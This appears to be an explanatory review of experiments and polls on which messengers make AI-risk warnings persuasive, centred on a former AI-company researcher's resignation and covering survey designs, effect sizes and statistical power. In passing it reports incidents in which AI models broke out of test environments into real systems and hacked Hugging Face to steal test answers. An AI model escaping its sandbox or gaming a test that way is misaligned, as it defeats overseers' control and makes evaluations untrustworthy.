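# Former AI insiders and other messengers of AI risk: what message-testing experiments show

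## What is being compared, and how is a messenger tested?

People judge a warning partly by who gives it. Persuasion researchers call the person or group behind a statement the messenger, and they try to measure how much the messenger matters when the words stay the same. This is now a practical question for people who campaign about the dangers of advanced AI, because several of the best-known warnings have come from former employees of the companies building it. Campaigners want to know whether a former employee persuades more than a scientist, a company executive or an activist, and whether it helps to tell the audience what the speaker gave up by leaving. No published experiment appears to have compared all four messengers, so most of the evidence comes from narrower studies and from other fields.

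The warning that drew the most attention came on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and explained why on X. Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from very large amounts of text. In his first post, which the Turkish news site Harici reproduced, he accused both companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence" and "gambling with our lives". A day later, Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reported that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their shares vest (become theirs to keep), and that Coxon had left after four.

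Anyone who followed the story that week took in at least four things together. The first was an argument that companies under pressure to race will skip steps in overseeing their systems and may end up with an AI that nobody can control. People outside the industry can make that argument, and many have. The second was inside knowledge. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but "express fear privately", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Only somebody who had worked among them could report that. The third was Coxon's break with the employer, which was public and on bad terms. The fourth was the stated sacrifice, the sentence telling the audience what the speaker lost.

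A messenger can have some of these features without the others. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. The audience got the argument from someone with inside knowledge who had made no break and no sacrifice. Axios noted that other researchers had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested, so they made a break without this particular loss.

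Coxon's sacrifice was also less clear-cut than the headline suggests. He still held equity in OpenAI, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* observed that he would have more career choices after the resignation than the week before. Coxon used the sentence about equity to deny a motive, saying "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". A listener might also take it as a costly signal, an act too expensive for an insincere person to imitate. Somebody who never had any shares could truthfully make the same denial without having given up anything that would signal sincerity.

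News outlets then led with different parts of Coxon's credentials. *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026) led with his role in building the technology, while Axios led with the equity. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, ran in Fortune under a headline about what Coxon saw in three years "at the lab", although those years covered both companies and he spent only four months of them at Anthropic.

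### Four messengers who overlap

A former employee, or former insider, is someone who used to work at an AI company, whether or not they gave anything up by leaving. A scientist speaks from expertise in the field, usually at a university. An executive helps run a company that builds AI. An activist works for a campaign or organisation trying to change the law or the industry.

Real people can fit more than one of these descriptions. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whom journalists call the "godfather of AI", is both a scientist and a former insider. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, served as its chief scientist and resigned in 2024, so he fits three of the four descriptions. Hubinger is a scientist by occupation, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher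 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* described him as "a serving executive". Coxon has talked about moving into independent commentary or joining an auditing or transparency agency, and a few years of commentary could make "activist" a fair description too.

An experimenter has to choose how to describe the messenger. Suppose one group reads a warning from "a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist" and another reads the same warning from "a former Google researcher". Both descriptions fit Hinton, so any difference in the answers would come from the source label, the words naming who made the statement. Results about "scientists" or "insiders" are always results about a particular label, and a slightly different one might have done better or worse.

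### Why views and polls do not measure the messenger

Lichtenberg's comparison figures make it hard to treat a post's view count as a measure of its messenger. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with what Lichtenberg calls a nearly identical post, which drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post reached roughly 1 million views in 48 hours. The counting periods differ, so the ratios are loose, but Coxon's post drew about 16 times as many views as Leike's and perhaps 100 times as many as Sharma's. All three were former insiders with a similar warning, and these differences are far too large to attribute to the status they shared.

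The equity does not explain it either. When Axios published the news about the shares, the post already had more than 115 million views.

Much else had changed by September 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Asked why this post drew wide attention when so many similar ones had not, Coxon pointed to timing and to those incidents. Hubinger and two other Anthropic researchers backed the claims almost at once, so the audience soon heard from researchers still at Anthropic as well as from the man who had quit.

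Lichtenberg puts most weight on public opinion about data centers, which were not yet a political issue when Hinton left Google. In three opinion trackers (Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup), an even three-way split became majority opposition in February and March 2026. By the time Coxon posted, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building data centers rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity rates. At least two other pollsters put opposition to a local data center at 71% or more. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, had moved to pause or restrict construction. On this account, Coxon spoke to people who were already angry with AI companies.

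This account was reconstructed after the fact, and it doesn't easily explain why Sharma, who posted in the same weeks that opinion was turning, got a small fraction of the attention. Worry about electricity bills is also different from worry about extinction. But even a partly correct account undermines the inference from view counts to persuasion. If the public mood, the summer's incidents and the colleagues' support could each have added to the post's reach, nobody can say how much was due to the messenger. Lichtenberg adds that attention can generate more attention, since people find a claim more plausible the more often they encounter it, and concludes that Coxon's reach is no evidence of greater credibility than Sharma's or Hinton's.

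View counts also don't measure persuasion, because a view means only that a post appeared on a screen. Some viewers will have agreed already, and others will have thought it nonsense. Huamani wrote that the posts reached more than 100 million people, but Axios counted views, and one person can account for many views.

Polls measure what people think, but comparing different polls is an unreliable way to measure a messenger's effect. Fear of AI was already widespread a year before the September poll that The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) placed "in the wake of warnings from industry figures", a phrase that could easily lead a reader to conclude that the warnings had produced the result. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News/YouGov survey of October 2025 in which 53% of American adults thought it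 at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In between, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely. The 53% and 27% figures are 26 points apart, and both come from before Coxon's resignation. The surveys asked different populations different questions, and such differences can outweigh any effect a single speaker might have.

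Subtracting one poll's result from another's can even get the direction of a messenger's effect wrong. In May 2026, 71% of Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In October, after Coxon, an AP-NORC poll put the figure at 64%, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). This seven-point difference doesn't show that Coxon reassured people.

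Repeating the same question is better, but it still doesn't establish what caused any change. In April 2023, a month before Hinton left Google, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In a second YouGov (2023) survey that November, 43% were. Hinton may have raised concern while other news lowered it, or he may have had no effect. An average can also hide differences between groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Coxon's resignation was only one of the events in those three years.

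Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, is the closest thing to a before-and-after reading around Coxon. It put concern that future AI could threaten human survival at 73%, but that single figure does not show whether the month's news raised concern. The poll also repeated a March question about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers had hardly changed. This does not show that the warnings failed, because the repeated question was about daily life rather than extinction.

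### How the tests work

All these comparisons lack a second group of people who received the same warning in the same week from someone else. A survey experiment creates that group. The researcher recruits a sample and has a computer randomly assign each person to one version of a text, called an arm. Everyone then answers the same questions, and the researcher compares the average answers between arms. Because assignment is random, the arms should contain similar mixtures of optimists, pessimists and people who had already heard of Coxon. If the text is identical except for the source label, any difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the label.

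*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 1,601 Americans. The messages argued for public policies such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. According to PsyPost, some readers were told that a human policy expert had written the message, some that an expert AI model had, and a third group was told nothing about the author. To test messengers of AI risk, researchers would replace the policy message with a warning about AI and change the labels.

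Random assignment supports causal claims, so this design provides the strongest evidence. But participants are paid to read the text, whereas on X they might scroll past an unknown scientist and stop for a man who has just quit. The questions usually follow within minutes, so the answers don't show whether an effect lasts. Agreeing with a statement also takes less effort than signing a petition or calling a senator. The experiment also needs a group that reads no warning. Without one, it can show that the former employee's message did better than the activist's, but not whether either message changed anyone's mind.

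Campaigns and pollsters often use quicker methods, such as MaxDiff. Participants see a small set of items, such as four possible messengers, and pick the most and least compelling. This repeats with new sets until every item has appeared several times. If someone shown A, B, C and D picks A as best and D as worst, the researcher learns that A beats the other three and that B and C both beat D, which settles five of the six possible pairs. A simple way to score an item is to subtract the number of times it was picked as worst from the number of times it was picked as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. This produces a clear ranking even when people would have rated every item "very convincing" on an ordinary scale. But the ranking is only relative, so one item will come top even if none of them is persuasive. Participants are also judging what seems compelling, which may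 differ from what would change their own minds.

In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down to show their reactions as they listen to a script. The researcher plots the average from moment to moment, and a discussion usually follows. The opinion-research firm Engagious describes one on AI risk in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). The plan was to begin with people's current worries about AI, use the credibility gained there to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. In the second round, Engagious added a real example of harm involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and concluded that it made catastrophe more plausible to listeners. The second script also admitted that the risk sounds like science fiction. Because Engagious made both changes at once, comparing the rounds cannot show how much each contributed. Dial tests are good at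 finding the sentence where an audience loses interest or reacts badly, but they involve few people, and turning a dial up while listening does not show that a person's beliefs have changed.

In a before-and-after test, the researcher questions people, shows them a message and questions the same people again. Suppose support for regulation rises from 40% to 48%. Some of that rise may not be due to the message, because some participants will have guessed what the researcher hoped to hear, and others will have thought harder the second time. If a control group that saw an unrelated text went from 40% to 45%, the message accounts for only three of the eight points. Many such tests have no control group, so the researcher can't make this correction. Adding a control group and random assignment turns the test into a survey experiment, and a more precise one than usual, because the researcher knows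 each person's initial answers.

### Effect size

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the effect size d. It is the difference between two arms' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average.

In an invented example, people rate their concern about AI from 0 to 10. Those who read a warning from a scientist average 6.0, and those who read the same warning from a former employee average 6.4. If the standard deviation is 2.5, then d = (6.4 − 6.0) / 2.5 = 0.16. If people's answers varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1, the same 0.4-point gap would give d = 0.4, because it would be larger relative to the ordinary differences between people. When d is 0.16, the two groups' answers overlap almost entirely. If one person were picked at random from each group, there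 would be about a 55% chance that the one who read the former employee's warning was more concerned, assuming the answers follow a bell curve. If the groups did not differ, the chance would be 50%.

If the experiment also has a control arm that read no warning and averages 5.5, the former employee's warning has an effect of (6.4 − 5.5) / 2.5 = 0.36 relative to that arm, and the scientist's has an effect of 0.20. The 0.36 combines the effect of the warning with the effect of the person giving it. The former employee's advantage over the scientist is still only 0.16.

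## Which AI studies change the source of a message, and what did they find?

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read the same AI warning from either a former AI company employee or another messenger. No public preregistration (a plan researchers file before collecting data) seems to describe one either. Researchers can keep a preregistration private until they publish, so somebody may already be running such an experiment, particularly after the attention Coxon's resignation received.

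In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked people whether they agreed with a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, and why. A forum post, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, reported the objections. A reader commented that people may judge AI risk by whether people like them are worried about it, that most of those giving the warnings were nerdy white men, and that a wider range of messengers might help. One of the researchers replied that an experiment comparing messengers would be fairly simple to run, but doubted the reader's theory because the organisation's surveys had found that women were more supportive than men of pausing and regulating AI, and more likely to expect harm from it. The exchange was about messengers' gender and race, but the same design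 would work for former employees.

Some of the closest studies change the source of a message about AI, but the message is less alarming than a warning of catastrophe. The others test warnings of catastrophe but don't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the text.

### A scientist against a journalist

The best-controlled comparison is between a scientist and a news outlet. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) analysed answers from 2,142 Americans randomly assigned to read one of four short texts or, in the control group, nothing. Each group had about 430 people.

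The negative text warned that AI's demand for energy could rival that of whole countries, and that putting AI into every Google search, for example, would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. The positive text claimed that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. Each text came in two versions, one citing a scientist or a scientific study and the other citing "a recent news article". The two versions differed only in the source they cited and the link to it.

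Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). Their ratings depended heavily on the content of the text and hardly at all on its source. Compared with the control group, the negative text lowered ratings by 28.4 points when it cited a scientist and 30.4 points when it cited a news article. The positive text raised them by 20.4 points with the scientist and 20.7 with the news article. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of a little under 60 points, so the negative text had an effect of nearly d = 0.5, and the 2-point gap between its two sources was about d = 0.03. The margin of error on that gap is roughly 8 points either way, so either source could have a modest advantage, but not a large one.

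The participants had also rated their trust in information from several sources before they read anything. In the control group, scientists averaged about 74 out of 100 and news media about 47, a gap of nearly 28 points. Despite this gap in stated trust, scientists were not measurably better than news media at changing beliefs about the environment.

Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies is closer to what campaigners want. The negative text raised this support by 7.6 points when it cited a scientist and by 3.3 points when it cited a news article. Only the 7.6-point rise is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the source made a difference, because the 4.3-point gap between the two has a margin of error of about 6 points. The data are compatible with anything from a small advantage for the journalist to an advantage of nearly 11 points (about d = 0.2)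 for the scientist, which is large enough that campaigners might care about it.

Brodeur and colleagues compared a scientist with a journalist as the source of two kinds of text, measuring 14 outcomes for each. The source made a statistically significant difference to only one outcome. After reading the positive text, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge was 9 points stronger if the source was a scientist (p = 0.036). With 28 comparisons, about one or two would be significant by chance even if the source never mattered.

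The contrast may have been weak. Brodeur and colleagues describe the news version as media coverage of scientists' findings, and it contained the same figures as the scientist version, so readers could have credited scientists in both. The label was also just a few words in a paragraph, with no name, face or information about the speaker's career. Some readers evidently noticed it, though. When asked at the end what the study had been about, people who had read the news versions were more likely to choose "media bias" than people who had read the scientist versions.

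None of the texts mentioned catastrophe. The closest the experiment came to the subject was a question about whether AI would affect humanity positively or negatively. The negative text about electricity lowered those answers by 10.1 points when it cited a scientist and by 10.9 when it cited a news article. Without adjustment for the participants' backgrounds, both effects were just under 8 points. The text therefore made people more pessimistic about AI in general, by nearly the same amount whichever source it cited.

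A journalist is not one of the four messengers campaigners are choosing between, so the practical lesson is only that the word "scientist" added little to a text already full of numbers. None of the texts included inside knowledge, which may be a former employee's main advantage.

### Six sources and about a hundred people for each

An experiment in China is closer to the comparison campaigners want because it included both scientists and AI companies as sources. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an April 2026 study of 635 Chinese adults. Each participant spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post about a risk from AI on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Zhang attributed the post to an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, or popular science influencers. The risk was either "visible" or "invisible", so there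 were 12 versions.

Participants reported their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing the post. They also rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. Zhang has released the raw data, but no paper with the results appears to be public yet. The data description doesn't make clear whether the posts kept the same wording across all six sources, or whether any of the risks were catastrophic.

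Even with results, comparing scientists with AI companies would only partly answer the question about insiders. A company is an institution with something to sell, so readers might take its warning either as a reluctant admission or as a boast about how powerful its product is. Coxon mentioned his lost equity to keep readers from taking his warning as a boast.

The size of the groups will also limit what people can learn from the experiment. With 635 people and six sources, each source has about 106 readers. Two groups of that size give researchers the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference, at the 5% significance level, only if the true difference is roughly 0.38 standard deviations (d = 0.38) or more. If answers on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.3, for example, the two sources' averages would have to differ by about half a point.

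Messenger effects may well be smaller than that. If the true difference between scientists and AI companies were d = 0.2, which is several times the gap that Brodeur and colleagues found in beliefs about the environment, Zhang's experiment would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it. A careless reader could take a nonsignificant result to mean that the source doesn't matter. A significant result would also be misleading, because with groups of this size no difference below about 0.27 can reach statistical significance. The estimate would exaggerate the true difference by at least a third.

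Six sources also make 15 pairs, and a researcher who tests them all has a good chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real. The simplest correction is to require stronger evidence for each pair, which raises the smallest reliably detectable difference to about 0.52. Comparing two sources for visible risks alone leaves only about 53 people in each group, so even without the correction, a difference would have to be about 0.54 to be reliably detectable.

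Zhang asked about trust both before and after the post, which helps with part of this problem. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.8, which is plausible over a few minutes, adjusting for the earlier answers lowers the threshold from 0.38 to about 0.23. This adjustment works for trust in AI and trust in science. Fear of AI and the credibility of the information matter most for a warning, but Zhang seems to have measured them only once, so the same adjustment isn't possible.

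### A former OpenAI employee's essay

One experiment gave randomly assigned readers a text by a former AI company employee. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about catastrophic risk. ("P(doom)" is informal shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Most of the experts had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, or were doctoral students in the field, and about two-thirds were academic researchers.

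Each expert rated nine statements about AI risk, read one of four passages and rated the statements again. One passage was by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wrote a leading AI textbook, and summarised the case for worrying about whether people can keep advanced AI aligned with their aims. Another came from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and described a vivid near-future scenario. The third came from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by the technologist Bill Joy, which concentrates on the dangers of technologies other than AI. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a WIRED news article about preventing malicious use of AI, which didn't mention extinction or human-level AI.

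Field found no statistically significant differences in how the passages changed the experts' views. Concern rose slightly after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The experts also rated how plausible and convincing their passage was, and Russell's scored highest. Field concludes that expert-backed arguments were generally received better than alarmist scenarios or media pieces.

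Russell and Aschenbrenner wrote different things in different styles, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the author from that of the argument. It therefore doesn't show that a scientist is a more effective messenger than a former insider. Some of the experts' written comments suggest that the argument mattered. One expert objected to predicting improvements by orders of magnitude within a set number of years, and compared this to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts. Another complained of naive extrapolation from a graph. Both were probably responding to Aschenbrenner, who relies heavily on trend lines, and Russell could have met the same objection if he had made the same argument.

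Only 87 of the 111 experts got past the reading to the final part of the survey, or about 22 per passage if they were evenly split. If an irritating passage made some readers give up, those left in that group would be unusually tolerant of it. About 90% of the experts Field emailed did not respond at all. The audience was also unusual, since AI researchers can check an argument against their own knowledge, while most of the public has to rely more on the person making it.

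The calculation for Zhang's experiment also works for the others. These figures assume equal group sizes, one comparison and no adjustment for earlier answers.

| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection (d) | Chance of detecting a true difference of d = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brodeur and colleagues: scientist and journalist | 430 | 0.19 | 83% |
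| Zhang: any two sources | 106 | 0.38 | 31% |
| Zhang: any two sources, one type of risk | 53 | 0.54 | 18% |
| Field: any two passages | 22 | 0.85 | 10% |

Field's null result is weak evidence that the passages had equal effects, because with so few readers, the study was likely to detect a difference only if one argument worked much better than the others.

### When the source changes the message

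Changing the speaker can also change what the audience learns, even if the experimenter only wants to test the speaker. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* tested several written arguments for AI risk, and people who read the one that appealed to expert opinion lowered their estimates of the danger. In a discussion of the study, a commenter pointed out that this argument implied experts put the chance of disaster at around 5%. Many readers had started with a higher figure, so deferring to the experts meant becoming less worried.

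The commenter suggested testing named experts with more extreme views, such as Hinton. That would be informative, but readers who know that Hinton is very worried may take his name as a stronger warning, even when the rest of the message stays the same. An unnamed "former employee" avoids this problem but is less like the people audiences encounter in the news.

Chinese students in one experiment rated AI as slightly more useful after reading criticism of it from experts than after reading criticism from non-experts. In *Expertise and emotion*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed 102 participants negative posts about AI under invented Weibo profiles, six of which looked expert and six of which did not. They modelled the profiles on real accounts with more than 300,000 followers. The experts among those accounts included scientists, executives of leading AI companies and people who recommended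 AI products. On a seven-point scale, participants rated AI's usefulness at 4.77 on average after experts' posts and 4.58 after the others (about d = 0.17).

Liu and colleagues suggest that distrust of experts made people react against what they said. But the researchers used ChatGPT to write two different posts for each profile, one more emotional than the other, so the experts and non-experts did not make the same criticisms. With only six profiles on each side, a couple of unusually weak criticisms attributed to experts could have produced the difference. Perceived usefulness is also a poor measure of whether a warning worked, since someone can come to see AI as both more useful and more dangerous.

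Liu and colleagues did ask about danger. Their questions on anxiety included whether AI might harm humans in pursuit of a goal. Less emotional posts produced less anxiety when they came from experts, but the source made little difference for more emotional posts. This may mean people find a calm expert reassuring even when the expert is critical. But the posts again differed between profiles. The experiment also grouped scientists with executives, so it can't show which of them had the effect.

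Campaigners can also appeal to scientists as a group. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (*Science Communication*, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that used messages about scientific agreement to test the gateway belief model. In this theory, learning that experts agree first changes people's estimates of how much agreement there is, then their own beliefs, and finally their support for action. The messages led people to think that more scientists agreed. This perception went along with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, which in turn went along with greater support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness.

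These effects on support were indirect and need careful interpretation, because the researchers did not randomly assign hope as they can a message. People who are hopeful about AI may support research for some other reason, such as a general liking for technology, and that would make the link between hope and support look stronger than it is. Beliefs mattered more when people had little confidence that scientists could work together well, and hope mattered more when they had a lot.

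The messages promoted beneficial AI rather than warning of catastrophe, and they were used to test whether agreement among scientists persuades people, not to compare a scientist with an insider. A consensus message also can't keep the text constant while changing the speaker, because the text itself says that scientists agree. A consensus message about AI risk would need a claim that most scientists accept. In Field's survey, 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought that people generally overstate those risks. A campaign could truthfully cite the 77%, but that would be a much milder warning than Coxon's.

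### Catastrophe without a comparison of speakers

Other studies are about AI but don't compare messengers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment on whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it. Participants answered questions, read a packet of material and answered again. Four packets varied in the type of AI system they described and whether the language was humanlike. A fifth, called "Doomsday", contained articles about severe, large-scale risks to society. The researchers included it to check whether a single reading session could shift views enough for their questions to detect the change. Messenger experiments need a control group for the same reason. But the Doomsday packet differed from the others in its content, so it provides no evidence about who should give a warning.

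*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys taken before and after an event at Harvard University that March. The event consisted of a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority had little room to rise, and went from 93% to 96%.

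A 20-point rise in the median is large, but the event had no control group and no other speaker for comparison, and the audience had chosen to hear a talk about extinction.

Among attendees who knew little about the topic before the event, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised theirs and 20% lowered them. The whole sample was only 89, so the subgroups must have been small, but the pattern is plausible because people who have thought about a question for years have usually heard the arguments already. If it holds more widely, an experiment on people who follow AI closely may produce little change whichever messenger it uses. This may apply to Field's study, whose sample consisted entirely of experts.

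## What have advocacy groups' message tests found about who should give the warning?

Several groups concerned about AI have published some results from their message tests. These tests mostly compared messages rather than messengers. Only one led to a finding about any of the four messengers, that warnings from AI executives did not convince conservatives. No campaign or pollster appears to have published a test with a former AI company employee as the spokesperson, either before Coxon's resignation or in the three months since.

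### Executives' warnings and a real incident

The finding about executives comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which covers the dial tests whose second script told the story of Hugging Face. The sessions took place on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first script argued that listeners should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that build advanced AI, had warned about them. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

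For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the incident. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* explained that a group of OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and it horrified many of them. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

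Engagious replaced a script that appealed to important people's belief in a danger with one that described something that had happened. Because it did not compare two speakers, the test does not show that executives make poor messengers. A professor's opinion might also have failed in the first script, and Altman might have done well in the second, describing what his own company's models had done.

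Former employees can say only that they worked at an AI company and are now frightened, which requires the same sort of trust as the first script, or they can describe a particular safety test that went wrong, which gives listeners a fact to consider. The dial tests give campaigners a reason to try the second approach first, although neither script featured a former employee.

The two scripts also differed in ways besides the admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Engagious replaced the claim that AI is "making people dumber" with "dehumanizing", which scored much better. Problems like this came early in the script, so a stronger opening could have made the catastrophe more believable regardless of the evidence that followed. More news about the incident had also come out in the weeks between the two scripts.

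Engagious doesn't give the size of the groups. If each had eight people, which is typical for a focus group, about 16 conservatives heard each script. Even with random assignment, which these tests did not use, comparing two groups of 16 would reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation (d = 1) or more. The conclusion about conservatives also combines reactions to three men with quite different reputations. Conservatives might have believed one and dismissed the other two, but Engagious doesn't publish separate scores for each man.

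This may be because people discount whatever technology leaders tell them about AI. In a March 2026 poll of 2,716 Americans, reported in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 67% distrusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses. But the question was about reassurances, and someone who doubts an executive's reassurances might still believe the same executive's warnings, because a warning seems less likely to help the company.

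Reactions during a dial test may also fade once people think the message over. In *UK Compass*, a British study of AI messages, messages that offered hope without a named actor or a concrete plan did well in the moment but "collapsed on reflection". The Hugging Face story is more concrete, so its effect might last longer, but Engagious reports no follow-up interviews.

Participants in the first round also supported all six policies in the script, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. This result may matter more to a campaign that mainly wants regulation. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. Conservatives did not need to believe Musk, Altman or Amodei to support them, although they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

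National polling supports the same conclusion. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. In it, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. These figures may be somewhat high because people tend to agree with statements in surveys. But if agreement really is near 85%, even an excellent messenger could raise it by only a few points. A test of messengers would need a question that divides people more evenly, or one about what they would do.

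### Ranking eighteen messages

The largest published message test on AI risk, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), compared topics. It was a MaxDiff survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six topics: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to find the messages most likely to make people take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

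Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random from a set of 18. Each person saw each message about 3.3 times on average, and each message appeared roughly 3,500 times across the whole sample.

The 18 messages make 153 possible pairs. Each answer compares five pairs, so one person's 15 answers cover at most 75, about half. The ranking therefore depends on combining many people's answers. With 1,063 participants, each pair gets about 520 direct comparisons, which is plenty for an overall ranking. A small subgroup, such as one age band within one party, provides far fewer.

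Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. The abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The extinction messages may have persuaded some people even though they came last, since MaxDiff gives only relative scores and the survey had no control group. The survey also took place nine months before the Hugging Face incident. If a real case can make catastrophe seem plausible, as Engagious found, existential risk might rank higher now. People also don't always act on messages they find compelling. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues also ran, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue. They often thought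 it was up to them to retrain.

The survey offers only indirect evidence about messengers. Trippenbach and colleagues also classified the messages by tactic: describing a risk, appealing to consensus, using social proof (pointing to what other people think or do) or telling a story. In messages about jobs and children, describing the risk worked better than the other tactics. With consensus and social proof, readers have to rely on other people's judgement, as they did with the first Engagious script, which cited executives. The weaker performance of these two tactics fits the idea that describing a concrete danger persuades people more than telling them that others are worried.

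That comparison has the same weakness, though, because the wording changed along with the tactic. The researchers kept the messages similar in length, but they could still differ in clarity, vividness and content. Telling people that many others agree is also different from showing them a warning from one named person with a particular career.

One of the 18 messages did have a recognisable speaker, someone whose AI therapist had seemed good until it made them doubt what was real. This message did so badly that it lowered the score of the whole mental health theme. The theme's other two messages averaged about zero, meaning that people picked them as best and worst about equally often. Readers may have disliked the story, found the wording odd or had little reason to believe an anonymous person. One sentence is too little evidence to conclude that people harmed by AI are poor messengers.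 The result does show that a single message can greatly affect a theme's score when the theme has only three, as the existential risk theme also does.

### Trusted outlets, known authors and a live speaker

An older set of tests came closer to measuring whether the source of a warning matters. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, ran seven online surveys of 50 Americans each. Each survey used a different article or video about AI. Two came from Fox News, two from Time, and one each from The Economist, CNBC and CNN. Participants answered questions about human extinction before and after reading or watching the item.

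One question asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. The group counted participants as more aware if they added AI to their list or moved it higher. By this measure, 52% of people who saw the Economist item became more aware, as did 48% of those who saw the items from CNBC, CNN or Time (an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting advanced AI). About 30% did so after seeing the two Fox News items. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in the first four outlets, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox surveys.

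The Existential Risk Observatory suggested that reputable outlets are more effective. But each survey had only 50 people, so the gap between The Economist and Fox amounts to about 11 people, with a margin of error of roughly 19 percentage points either way. Chance is a less likely explanation when the four items from trusted outlets are grouped together and compared with the two from Fox. But the items also differed in content and length, and longer articles tended to raise awareness more. In an earlier round, CNN's item did far better than trust in CNN would predict, and the Washington Post's did far worse.

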